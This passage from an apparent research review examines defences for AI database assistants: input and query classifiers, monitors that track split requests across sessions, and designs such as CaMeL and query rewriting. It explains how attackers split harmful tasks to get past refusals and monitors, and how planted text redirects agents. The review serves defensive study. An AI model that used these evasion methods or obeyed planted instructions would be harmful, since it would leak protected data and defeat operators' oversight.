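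Chafik and colleagues used the dataset to train two small classifiers. SQLPromptShield checks the user's question before the main model processes it. If SQLPromptShield classifies the question as safe, the main model writes a query, and SQLQueryShield checks that query before the software runs it.

On examples held out of training, the question classifier caught 99.4% of malicious questions and the query classifier caught 99.6% of malicious queries. The team doesn't report false positive rates, but the other published scores imply almost no false alarms. Each check takes about 11 milliseconds, compared with the 3.5 seconds the whole system needs to produce a query.

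The scores are high partly because the test examples closely resemble the training examples. For instance, all 3,000 altered questions use variations on ten fragments of SQL. The team acknowledges that the classifiers may struggle with techniques missing from the dataset. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *SQLPromptShield*, the question classifier's training texts had a limit of 128 tokens, or nearly 100 words, so the scores don't show how well it handles longer messages.

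The paper's main result is a 70% improvement in security. The team gave 200 malicious questions from SQLShield to eight language models without any screens, and GPT-3.5 wrote malicious queries for 139 of the questions (69.5%). With the screens added, none of the 200 reached the main model. The 70% appears to be the difference between these two results.

The improvement would have been different with another starting model, because GPT-4 wrote malicious queries for 58.5% of the questions and CodeLlama for 43.5%. The test contained no harmless questions, so a screen that blocked every message would have achieved the same 70%. The question classifier stopped everything, so the query classifier had nothing to check. The team doesn't say whether the 200 questions were also in the training data.

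### A screen with three layers

Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Become Payloads*, added three checks to an assistant that uses GPT-4o to write queries:

1. **Input Security Shield** compares the message with a list of words and symbols common in SQL injection. It attaches a risk label and passes the message on.
2. **Threat Detection** uses a small language model to judge what the message is trying to do. The team trained it on SQL injection commands and ordinary conversations between airline customers and agents, 1,700 examples in all.
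3. **Query Signature Control** checks the SQL after GPT-4o has written it. It permits only certain characters and rejects queries containing listed keywords, such as commands that delete data.

The team tested the layers on five kinds of attack, including what it calls "combination" attacks. It describes these as combinations of the other techniques, but its published example is a request for flight details together with technical information about the database server. That is a mixed-intent request in nearly plain English, and it is the closest match to this report's subject in either study.

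| Layers in use | Combination attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check and small language model (message only) | 68% | 4.9% |
| Keyword check and query check | 89% | 2.2% |
| Small language model and query check | 100% | 2.7% |
| All three | 100% | 4.9% |

The two message layers together missed nearly a third of the combination attacks, and adding the query check caught the rest. The test was probably very small, though. Motlagh and colleagues don't give the number of combination attacks, but their percentages fit a set of 19, of which the message layers caught 13. A screen that misses one attack in seven would still catch all 19 in about one test out of 20, so this result is weak evidence that the full screen catches every combination attack.

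Adding the keyword check to the other two layers caught no additional attacks of any kind but raised the false positive rate from 2.7% to 4.9%. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, that would mean about 4,900 false alarms instead of 2,700.

The query check may also be too strict for ordinary work. Its list of forbidden keywords includes "join", which SQL uses to combine tables, and "group", which it uses to calculate totals by category. If the software applies the list literally, an employee couldn't get total sales by region. The team reports no false alarms from the query check alone, which suggests that the harmless prompts in its test didn't need such queries.

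The team also assumed that the system handles one SQL command at a time, which they list as a limitation. This matters for mixed-intent requests because a model may write a separate query for each task. Finally, the assistant connected to the database as the root user, which has unrestricted access, so the database would not have blocked a query that got past the screen.

### What the two tests leave out

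| Question | Chafik and colleagues | Motlagh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test join legitimate questions to forbidden ones? | Partly: it puts SQL fragments inside ordinary questions | Yes, in at least some combination attacks |
| Does it include harmless questions with several parts? | Not reported | Not reported |
| Did anyone who knew of the screen try to get past it? | Not reported | Not reported |
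| Does the screen know who is asking? | No | No |

A test needs harmless multi-part questions to show whether a screen recognises forbidden requests or just rejects messages that ask for two things. Without them, both kinds of screen would score equally well, but the second would block many ordinary users. Some questions in WikiSQL and Spider may ask for more than one thing, but the SQLShield team gives no separate results for them. Motlagh's team describes its harmless inputs only as normal user prompts.

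Neither team reports changing its attacks in response to what the screen blocked. A real attacker can do this, as the Synack tester did, so both screens could have higher error rates in real use.

The classifiers aren't given the user's identity, and a larger or harder test wouldn't fix that design problem. Database permissions, unlike the classifiers, can treat the payroll manager and the sales employee differently. Chafik and colleagues present their classifiers as more flexible than strict database rules, which can block legitimate work if they are badly chosen.

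### Checking the message or the query

A second experiment by Chafik and colleagues compares the two kinds of check more directly. They simulated an attacker who had tampered with a model's training data so that a trigger word in an ordinary question made the model write a harmful query. The question classifier flagged only 16 of 300 questions containing a trigger, while the query classifier flagged all 300 resulting queries. The researchers report that the complete system rejected 290, but don't explain why that number is lower.

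This case is extreme because the user's words gave almost no sign of the harm. A mixed-intent request contains the unauthorised instruction, so a message screen has more evidence to detect. A query check still has an advantage, because the model must name the salary table in its query to fetch the three salaries, however politely the employee asked and whatever else was in the message.

The simplest query checks are read-only filters like those described earlier. *AgentNLQ* (2026) builds one into a database assistant, and *DRL* (2026) puts one in a software layer between the model and the database.

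*DRL* explicitly excludes from its protection attacks that use a well-formed query to read data the database login is allowed to read. The salary query is this kind of attack when the assistant uses an application account. Nothing in the query indicates whether the person asking for salaries is allowed to see them.

A query check therefore also needs the user's identity and permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* supplied both, and found that checking the finished query also helped on BIRD, a set of questions about large, realistic databases. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a model that decides based on the question, and the second is for another model that checks the query.

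| Model | Forbidden requests refused | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% / 95% | 65% / 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% / 95% | 64% / 77% |
| Llama 3.1 | 83% / 93% | 51% / 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% / 87% | 50% / 77% |

Checking the query gave better results for all four models, although nearly a quarter of the refusals were still mistakes. That design divided the work between two models, while the design that judged the question used one model for both jobs, which may account for some of the gain. The advantage disappeared in some versions of the test. With worked examples in the prompts, GPT-4o-mini refused 73% of forbidden requests based on the question but only 62% based on the query.

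An operator could make this comparison without a language model by checking every query with an ordinary program, like the one that supplied the correct answers in this study. But such a program can't detect a user who combines several permitted answers to deduce a secret. In Liu and colleagues' *SafeNLIDB* tests, simple rules did badly against this kind of inference whether they examined the question, the query or the results. On the outside benchmark, they were right only 35% to 41% of the time.

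Some attacks never produce a suspicious query. When a model reveals the schema directly from its prompt, there is no query to check, though a message screen might catch the request. A query can also be valid and permitted but so slow that it disrupts the database for everyone else. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models can't easily predict how slow a query will be because they often don't know how large the tables are. *DRL* includes a separate check that rejects or rewrites queries that would read an entire large table.

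Researchers therefore generally recommend checking both the user's message and the finished query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* calls for cleaning the input and validating the query, and Pedro and colleagues proposed four defences for LangChain. Screening the message can stop some attacks before the model does any work. But an operator who can develop only one check has good reason to start with the query, provided the check also receives the identity of the person who asked.

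## Can a malicious aim be detected when it is spread over several messages?

Detectors can find some malicious requests that are split over several messages, mainly by judging the messages together. In one test, a guard model that judged each message alone did only slightly better than guessing. Keeping each user's most suspicious messages and judging them as a group improved detection. This method still raised many false alarms, and it works only if the operator knows which messages come from the same person.

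### Why one message may not contain the evidence

A split request, unlike a mixed-intent request, may never state the unauthorised instruction in any one message. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do, so only the full series of requests pointed to fraud.

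An honest applicant and a fraudster can send the same text, so a better filter for single messages wouldn't solve this. The filter lacks access to the sender's other requests.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a harmful task helps an attacker. They gave nine language models the same tasks in three forms: whole in one prompt, split across successive messages in one conversation, and split across separate sessions. An attempt counted as a success if the models supplied at least half of what the harmful aim required. The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. The models also refused less often when the tasks were split across separate sessions.

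Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models. The experiment also covered only two harmful aims, phishing and an incendiary weapon, so the averages may not hold for other kinds of misuse.

### Documented cases

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes the company's own investigation of a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malicious software. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the operator mostly asked for pieces of code that OpenAI calls "not inherently malicious". OpenAI believes the operator assembled the pieces elsewhere, but it couldn't verify this.

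The operator kept returning to the same code in different conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. This evidence was visible only in the conversation history. OpenAI banned the accounts but found no evidence that the model had given the operator abilities that public sources couldn't provide.

The AI developer Anthropic reported a larger case in 2025. Attackers running an espionage campaign split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and didn't tell the model their full purpose. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

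Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same method of running largely autonomous attacks has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. That finding is about automated attacks in general, so it doesn't show how often attackers split their requests. In both the OpenAI case and the 2025 espionage case, people used a general-purpose model to prepare or carry out attacks on others, not to extract records from a company's own database assistant.

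### Judging messages one at a time

To measure how hard split requests are to detect, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues needed questions that an attacker would have a reason to split. Safety-trained models had to refuse the questions, weaker models had to be unable to answer them, and capable models willing to answer had to agree on the answer. A language model wrote thousands of candidates, and about 1% passed every filter, leaving 50 biology questions. The team produced another 15 on cybersecurity.

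The team split each of these questions into a series of harmless-looking ones, and did the same with questions that models normally answer. A detector therefore had to tell which pieces came from a harmful question, and couldn't succeed just by recognising that a question had been split.

The eight-billion-parameter version of the guard model Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of 0.60 on the split requests, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its AUC was 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks, which put the harmful request in one prompt.

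The team then trained the guard model on a fifth of the examples. Its AUC rose to 0.76 on split requests and 0.89 on jailbreaks. This test favoured the defender because the training examples came from the same source as the attacks, a closer match than a real operator would usually have.

Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. The benchmark labels a piece as malicious because of the question it came from, but a student could ask the same thing for a good reason.

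### Keeping the most suspicious messages

A weak signal becomes more useful when a detector has many messages from the same user. Suppose a screen flags 5% of harmless messages and 15% of the pieces of a split request, and that its errors are independent. The operator waits until a user has sent 30 messages, then reports anyone with at least four flags. The operator would report 68% of users whose messages all belong to a split request, and 6% of harmless users.

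The advantage almost disappears if only three of a malicious user's 30 messages belong to the split request. The rule then reports 10% of malicious users, compared with 6% of harmless users.

Brown and colleagues designed their stateful defence to reduce this dilution:

1. The trained guard model scores each message for harmfulness.
2. The system stores up to 30 of each user's highest-scoring messages, from all sessions.
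3. When the user sends a new message, a language model reads the stored messages together and labels the user as harmful or benign.
4. If the label is harmful, the system refuses the user's later requests.

A simpler version kept only the most recent messages. It worked when about half of a malicious user's messages were harmful, but failed when harmful messages were rare, because newer harmless ones replaced them in the record.

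The table shows the AUC for each model. The last column measures how well the model ranks users, and the other two measure how well it ranks single messages.

| Model | Jailbreaks, one message | Split requests, one message | Split requests, user's stored messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.60 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 after training | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | – | 0.71 | 0.86 |

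The stored messages helped the larger model much more. Brown and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to learn from several examples in a prompt. An operator who adds a history to a small guard model may therefore gain little.

False alarms remained common. In one test, about one in 100 of a malicious user's messages was harmful, and the team set the threshold to catch 90% of malicious cases. Only 13% of the stateful defence's flags were correct, compared with 1.5% when messages were judged one at a time. The article calls the 87% of stateful flags that were wrong a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of harmless users who were flagged. Brown and colleagues conclude that split requests can still often get past detectors of this kind.

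The defence also needs a stable user identity, because if one person uses several accounts, each account has only part of the history. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes effort, since each new account may need its own payment or verification details, and that the switching can itself look unusual. They suggest that AI providers might adopt stronger identity checks, as banks have.

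### Would this work for a database assistant?

The tests used biology and cybersecurity questions, so the error rates don't carry over directly to database requests. Malicious database requests could be harder to detect. Part of a question about a dangerous organism may still score higher than most messages because of its subject, whereas part of an attempt to work out someone's salary may be an ordinary, permitted query. In the earlier example of two salary totals that together reveal one person's pay, neither total looks suspicious, so the system might not store either one. Even in *SafeNLIDB*, which gave the model the user's earlier questions, the trained models made many errors.

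Splitting a history across several identities is harder with a company's internal assistant than with a public chatbot, because employees normally sign in with company-issued accounts. The software can also record exactly which tables and columns each query used, so it doesn't have to infer them from the user's wording.

### Newer detectors that use a history

Magnet, Isak and Dressman's detector, records what a user has obtained and ignores the reasons the user gave. Experts first list the components that each harmful aim requires. A language model then reads the assistant's replies in each session and marks which of those components the assistant supplied. The system adds these to the user's record and flags the user once the record covers a set share of the components for any one aim.

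The test compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. One that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a history at all rather than from Magnet's method.

Many repeated messages in the history weakened Magnet less than the 20-message detector. In a separate test with 25 copies of one session's messages, the 20-message detector went from catching 59% of attacks to 43%, because the copies filled its list. Magnet dropped only from 73% to 66%, because it counts a component once however often it appears.

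About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, but the test had similar numbers of malicious and harmless users. A much smaller share would be correct in ordinary traffic, where malicious users are rare. Magnet can also detect only aims that experts have listed. A company could apply the same idea to a database by listing combinations of facts that no user should assemble, but it would have to think of each combination in advance.

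Giving a detector the entire history doesn't necessarily improve detection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compared a detector that judged each session separately with one that read the full log. Both lost about half their ability to catch attacks when the evidence was spread across sessions. Only a third detector, which kept the 50 most informative fragments, stayed effective. According to the study, harmless messages from different sessions can also combine into an instruction that manipulates the detector.

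Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested split requests within a single conversation with an AI agent. A monitor given only the agent's latest message reached an AUC of 0.90, and one given the whole conversation reached 0.96. The 0.90 is much higher than the 0.60 for Llama Guard 3, but Llama Guard was used to assess what the user asked, while this monitor was used to assess what the agent said and did, which can be openly harmful even when the latest request isn't.

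Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first alarm. An alarm counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful but no later than the action that achieved the attacker's goal. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, the monitor given the full conversation caught 96% of attacks but raised a well-timed alarm in only 17%. The monitor with the best timing reached 50%. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early alarms can interrupt legitimate work, though waiting too long risks raising the alarm after data has already left the system.

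The evidence a monitor judges also affects which attacks it can detect. The full-conversation monitor, which judged the combined intent of the tasks, had an AUC of only 0.52 on indirect prompt injection. When Pramod and colleagues told it to judge the agent's actions instead, its AUC rose to 0.99 on those attacks and fell slightly, to 0.95, on split requests. A language model generated the conversations and simulated the tools, so real conversations may give different results.

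### Linking messages from different accounts

A detector can also look for related messages from different accounts. In the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, a standard monitor scores each request, and the system groups requests with similar meanings. If a group contains enough suspicious messages, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Because most requests never reach this last step, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

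The team hid cyberattacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The system caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations, compared with 55% of attacks caught by the best standard monitor. With only ten times as many harmless conversations, it caught between 81% and 87% of attacks but wrongly blocked a somewhat larger share of harmless conversations. Its advantage over standard monitoring narrows as harmless traffic grows, and the team writes that the method "does not solve" the problem.

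*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to detect split requests without any information about who sent each message. The system learns to recognise pieces of the same malicious aim even when they concern different subjects. A second check reduces false alarms about harmless users who ask about related subjects. On an artificial stream of requests, the system detected more than 76% of malicious aims and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

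A later study, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used harmless requests for the same things that attackers needed. It found that when a service can't link an attacker's identities, none of ten detection policies stopped the attacks while staying within the permitted limits on wrongly blocked requests.

### The costs of keeping histories

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A stateful defence extends that surveillance because the operator keeps messages after the conversation ends. It also selects the messages that look most suspicious, which may include questions about a user's health, legal problems or complaints about an employer. Linking accounts goes further by comparing messages from unrelated people. Stronger identity checks would make histories more reliable, but Sun and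 colleagues note that they also reduce privacy and access to the service.

An operator could store less data by using a method such as Magnet, which needs only a list of the components a user has obtained. But if the operator deletes the messages, a reviewer can't check whether a flag was justified, and a user who appeals has less evidence.

The operator must also decide how long to keep the history. A record limited to 30 messages has no expiry date, so one odd question can stay in it for years if the user never sends enough higher-scoring messages to displace it. Deleting messages after 30 days would prevent this and protect users better, but the detector would then lose the early parts of any split request that takes longer.

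False alarms can also do more harm than with an ordinary input screen. An ordinary screen that makes a mistake blocks one message, which the user can rephrase, but a mistake in the defence from Brown and colleagues (2025) blocks all of the user's later requests. An analyst who compares salaries across many overlapping groups to study equal pay could easily resemble someone trying to deduce one person's salary.

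Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. These figures cover bans for every reason, not only misuse spread over several messages. They also don't show the overall error rate, because many wrongly banned users may never appeal and those who do may be more likely to be innocent.

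Some alarms are harder to classify as right or wrong. Pramod and colleagues created versions of their conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. Monitors based on most of the models still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. An operator might still want them for finding malicious users, but not for deciding when to interrupt the agent.

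Human review before any block would protect some innocent users, but it would also reduce users' privacy. If only 13% of flags were correct, as in the test described above, reviewers would read the messages of nearly seven innocent people for every malicious user they found.

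## What limits the damage when screening fails?

The most useful controls against a mixed-intent request check each query against the user's own permissions. If the sales employee's message gets past the input screen, this check can still keep the three salaries out of the answer. Many other published defences protect against text planted in the data and are much less effective when the user is the attacker.

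Much of the evidence comes from LangShield, which Pedro and colleagues built for the LangChain framework. Its four defences preload data, filter queries, rewrite queries and check results with a second model.

### Giving the model less to work with

An application can reduce the risk by preloading data, which means looking up the current user's records and putting them in the prompt before the model writes anything. The model can then answer questions about those records without a live query. If the model also has no way to query the user table, a user can't make it fetch someone else's record.

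In the 2023 study by Pedro and colleagues, preloading the user's data into the prompt stopped both attacks that read other people's data. It added an average of 0.7 milliseconds, assuming the database was next to the application server. The larger drawback is a longer prompt, which makes each answer slower and more expensive and may exceed the model's limit. Preloading suits a chatbot that discusses one customer's orders, but not one for a shop manager who may ask about any product in any month, because the whole sales table won't fit in a prompt.

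The application can also leave forbidden tables and columns out of the schema in the prompt. Fei and colleagues found that this roughly halved the number of times one model, DeepSeek-Coder, used real columns that the user's role couldn't access, from about 495 to 245. Some cases remained because a model can guess a column's name. Models also tended to write a query from permitted or invented columns when they should have refused, so an employee could get a plausible answer to a different question.

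*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter option, the "action-selector" pattern. Programmers write the permitted queries in advance and leave blanks for values such as dates. The model only chooses a query and fills in the blanks. If none of the queries returns colleagues' salaries, no message can make the model retrieve them.

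If the payroll manager needs such a query, the software still has to check who is asking before running it. The database assistant also fails on any question the developers didn't foresee, though answering those questions is the main reason to have one.

### Filtering and rewriting the query

LangShield's filter compares each query the model writes with a list of permitted operations. If the list contains only SELECT, the filter blocks a query that deletes a table before it reaches the database. Like the read-only account discussed earlier, it would still allow the salary query, which only reads data.

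Query rewriting addresses that gap. Suppose user 5 asks for all email addresses, and the model writes this query:

`SELECT email FROM users`

LangShield replaces the table's name with a smaller query that selects only user 5's record:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS own_rows`

The inner query returns one row, and the outer query takes the email address from that row. User 5 asked for everyone's address but gets only one. The model's mistake does no harm because the other addresses never reach the model.

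Rewriting a query took 1.87 milliseconds on average. It works only if the developer lists every sensitive table and the software finds every mention of those tables, even in a complicated query. The conditions must also differ between roles, so that the payroll manager can still see everyone's salary. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to show that their techniques are sound.

### Tying database access to the user

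Database makers now offer ways to enforce such limits inside the database. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes one for AlloyDB, a PostgreSQL-based database. A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. The developer writes a view with a blank for the user's ID, and the application fills it in for each request. The application's login can read the view but not the table behind it.

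If an airline customer asks where their bag is, the database view contains only that customer's bags. The airline can use a single login for all its customers without giving each of them access to everyone's records. Google presents this as protection against both malicious prompts and overly broad queries that a model writes for an innocent user.

The user's ID should not pass through the model. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool* strongly recommends supplying it through parameters the model can't see. The job-board chatbot described earlier had the ID in its prompt, where a false claim could override it.

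Oracle offers a similar product, Deep Data Security, which can limit access to individual table cells. Oracle's *Fine-Grained Data Authorization* explains that the application attaches the user's identity, roles and attributes to the database connection. The product also lets trusted application code temporarily raise a user's privileges for a specific operation. Developers would need to prevent the model from using that feature, or the assistant could become a confused deputy again.

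According to Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent*, all users of a Genie assistant share its author's credentials for computing power, but each user can see only the data their own permissions allow.

These descriptions come from the makers, not from independent tests. Administrators still have to write correct rules, and even correct rules don't stop users from combining permitted answers to deduce a secret. *Data Agents Under Attack*, by Wang and colleagues, also identifies this risk.

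Blocking a query in the database can also leave the user without an answer. If the model combines the sales and salary questions in one query, an error on the salary data may keep the user from getting even the sales figures. Fei and colleagues describe this result as safe for the database but not useful to the user.

The assistant could avoid some of these errors if the model were given the user's permissions and wrote its queries to fit them, but models don't do this reliably. With the access policy in its prompt, GPT-5 broke the policy in 2.6% of cases on the easiest of three benchmarks and 17.8% on the hardest. It wrongly refused 2.0% and 4.5% of cases on the same two benchmarks, respectively. Including the policy in the prompt can make the assistant more helpful, but the database still has to enforce it.

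### Checking the results

LangShield's last defence is LLM Guard, a second model that checks the query's results before they reach the main model. LLM Guard has no access to the database. If it flags a suspected attack, the software stops and doesn't pass the results to the main model.

Pedro and colleagues report that LLM Guard detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five. Each check took 0.43 seconds on average. In the 2023 study, an earlier version took about 0.4 seconds and made answers 8% to 20% slower.

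The detection figure doesn't show how often LLM Guard raises false alarms. Every prompt in the test was malicious, so a guard that rejected everything would have scored 100%. LLM Guard checks the results for malicious instructions, so it would probably let through three salaries, which are ordinary data. The guard is itself a language model, so planted text might manipulate it too, and Pedro and colleagues consider it only a partial defence.

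False alarms at this point can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. *VeriGrey* (2026), which presents a tool for testing AI agents, examined a different detector that checked the output of every tool an agent used. With no attacks present, the detector reduced the agent's success rate on users' tasks from 85.0% to 50.4%. Attacks generated by the testing tool still succeeded 21.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a simpler set. The most effective defence in the study was restricting which tools the agent could use.

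The table shows how the defences performed against the seven attacks in the 2023 study. The study used a read-only database account instead of the query filter.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Four that delete or change data | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | Two that read other users' data | 1.87 ms |
| Preloading | The same two | 0.7 ms |
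| Second model | A false answer and an extra query, both from planted text | 0.4 s |

Every attack failed against at least one defence, but only the second model stopped the false answer. An operator who left that model out to save time would have no protection against that attack.

### Dropping the model's privileges

All four LangShield defences work around a model that may already be following an attacker's instructions. Operators can also limit what such a model could do. David C recommends assuming that an attacker who controls the model's input can use every tool the model can. For example, if it would be unacceptable to give every user a database assistant's login, that login has too many permissions.

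The earlier rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it processes, would stop the assistant from fetching the salaries for the sales employee. It also applies to text that arrives later. If the employee asks for a summary of customer reviews and one review contains a planted instruction, the model should have no more privileges after reading it than the customer who wrote it. It could still summarise the text, but it couldn't query the sales table.

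Applying this rule strictly would prevent much useful work. An assistant often reads some records, notices something odd and runs another query to investigate. If outsiders wrote any of those records, the assistant would lose the access it needs to run that query. Developers have therefore looked for ways to separate the part of the system that acts from the part that reads outside text.

### Separating plans from outside text

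CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this with two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. It never reads outside text.
2. A quarantined model extracts information from outside text. It can't use any tools.
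3. Ordinary software runs the plan. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these labels against the operator's policies and allows or blocks the action.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him a message. An attacker has posted their own address in the chat and claimed it is Bob's. The privileged model writes the plan without reading the chat, so the attacker's post can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change the address. The software records that the address came from the chat, so a policy can stop the assistant from sending the message there.

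*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, the set of agent tests described earlier, with comparable performance on users' tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's completion rate as 67% and argue that many of the failures occur because it treats all outside data as equally risky.

Tallam and Miller also estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. If the quarantined model had to process ten emails, a user might wait more than ten seconds. In their tests, reusing earlier plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary software cut delays by up to half.

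The labels can also be wrong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a plan sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an outside message contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though it depends on the message. A policy that relies on the label could then allow an action it should block.

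CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, an operator could require approval before the system disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks that approval step, the system returns the plan to the model for repair. Checking first avoids running a long plan that would fail at the end. However, the check also covers some paths the program would never take, so it can reject safe plans.

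### Designs for databases

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply several designs to ten example applications, including an assistant that queries databases and analyses the results in Python. They assume an attacker may control either the user's question or some of the data.

In the main design for this assistant, a model writes the query and the analysis code, and ordinary software runs both. No model reads the data, so instructions planted in a table can't reach one. But the assistant also can't check its results and try again if they are insufficient. OpenAI's in-house data agent, described earlier, relies on such retries to recover from a faulty filter.

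They also recommend running the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. This prevents the code from damaging other systems or sending data to an outside server. It doesn't stop sensitive data from reaching the user in an answer or a chart.

None of this blocks an unauthorised question from the user, because the model still reads the question and writes a query for it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest extra checks on the text entering and leaving the models, but note that such checks raise false alarms and that attackers can fool them. They also point out that databases have their own access rights.

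### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL and CaMeLoT both assume that the user's request is trustworthy. In CaMeL, if the sales employee asks for both sales figures and salaries, the privileged model can include both in the plan, and the software will run the plan unless a policy forbids the salary query. The operator could write such a policy, but it would have to check the employee's permissions.

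In another of the ten applications, a restaurant guest asks a booking assistant for a table for six and, in the same message, for the allergies that other customers have recorded. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a screen that classifies the message as a whole could pass this mixed-intent request.

Their remedy is to give the assistant the same access as the person using it. The guest can't see other customers' allergies, so the assistant can't either. They expect this won't affect the assistant's usefulness. The restriction doesn't stop instructions planted in a hotel description or a calendar entry, which would run with an innocent user's access.

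The table compares the designs on both problems.

| Design | Text planted in data | Unauthorised request from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Queries written in advance | No effect if the model never reads the results | Limited to the queries on the list |
| Plan fixed before reading data | Can't add steps but may change values | Not stopped |
| CaMeL | Policies can also block changed values | Stopped only if a policy covers the user's permissions |
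| User's own access | Limited to what the current user may do | Stopped if the user lacks permission |

Another common safeguard is asking the user to confirm each action. This can help an innocent user notice that planted text has changed an email's recipient. It wouldn't stop the employee who wants the salaries, because the employee would approve the query. To stop that query, the system would have to require approval from someone else, such as the owner of the salary data.

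Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one design aimed at malicious users. After the model turns a customer's message into a query, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its answer from the results alone. This prevents a customer from talking a car dealer's chatbot into offering a discount. For the salary question, the deletion comes too late because the query has already fetched the data.

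### Logging and failed attempts

Every control in the sequence can produce a record. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. Operators also need to know what normal use looks like.

He recommends paying particular attention to failed calls to tools and other software, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Two attacks described earlier fit this pattern. The Synack tester got stock replies for hours, and the support assistant refused 130 times before its first leak. An operator who responded to these failures might have stopped either attack before it succeeded.

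A single failure is weak evidence of an attack. Fei and colleagues note that a model may include a forbidden column in a query even when the user's question doesn't need it, and the database would then record a violation by an innocent employee. Repeated failures on different sensitive tables deserve more attention. To detect that pattern when queries run through an application account, investigators need a log that records the person who asked as well as the login that ran the query.

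Logging alone doesn't prevent attacks. An attack that works the first time leaves no failed attempts in the log, and by the time someone reads it, the data may be gone. A complete log also contains copies of users' questions and the records they received. If it includes the payroll manager's results, anyone who can read the log can see the salaries, so the operator has to restrict access to it too.

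### Why keep the input screen?

An input screen is still useful alongside these controls. It can stop crude attacks before the model does any work, and a message it flags can be an early warning even if the operator doesn't block it. It may also catch an openly malicious request from someone who is entitled to the data, which a permission check would allow.

Tallam and Miller propose adding a screen to CaMeL because CaMeL trusts the user's first message. The screen checks the reputation of links, looks for phrases meant to override instructions and measures how unusual the text is. It takes less than five milliseconds in their tests, but they don't report how many attacks it catches. It would probably let the salary question through, because the question contains no links or override phrases and is written in ordinary English.

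Adding layers helps most when they fail on different messages. Suppose a screen misses 20% of attacks and a later check misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 2% of attacks get past both. If the later check misses only attacks that the screen also missed, 10% get past both. An input screen and LLM Guard would probably both miss the salary request, since neither the message nor the results need to contain anything that looks like an attack. A permission check doesn't share this weakness, because it allows or blocks the query based on who is asking.

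False alarms add up too. If the screen wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and the later check wrongly blocks 3%, together they could block up to 5%. Strict controls also fail some users, such as those whose question isn't on the list of prepared queries, without raising an alarm.

An operator can reduce this drawback by giving each control a different job. If the database enforces each user's permissions, the screen doesn't have to catch every request for forbidden data. The operator can then raise the screen's threshold so that it blocks only the clearest attacks, and let doubtful messages through but log them.
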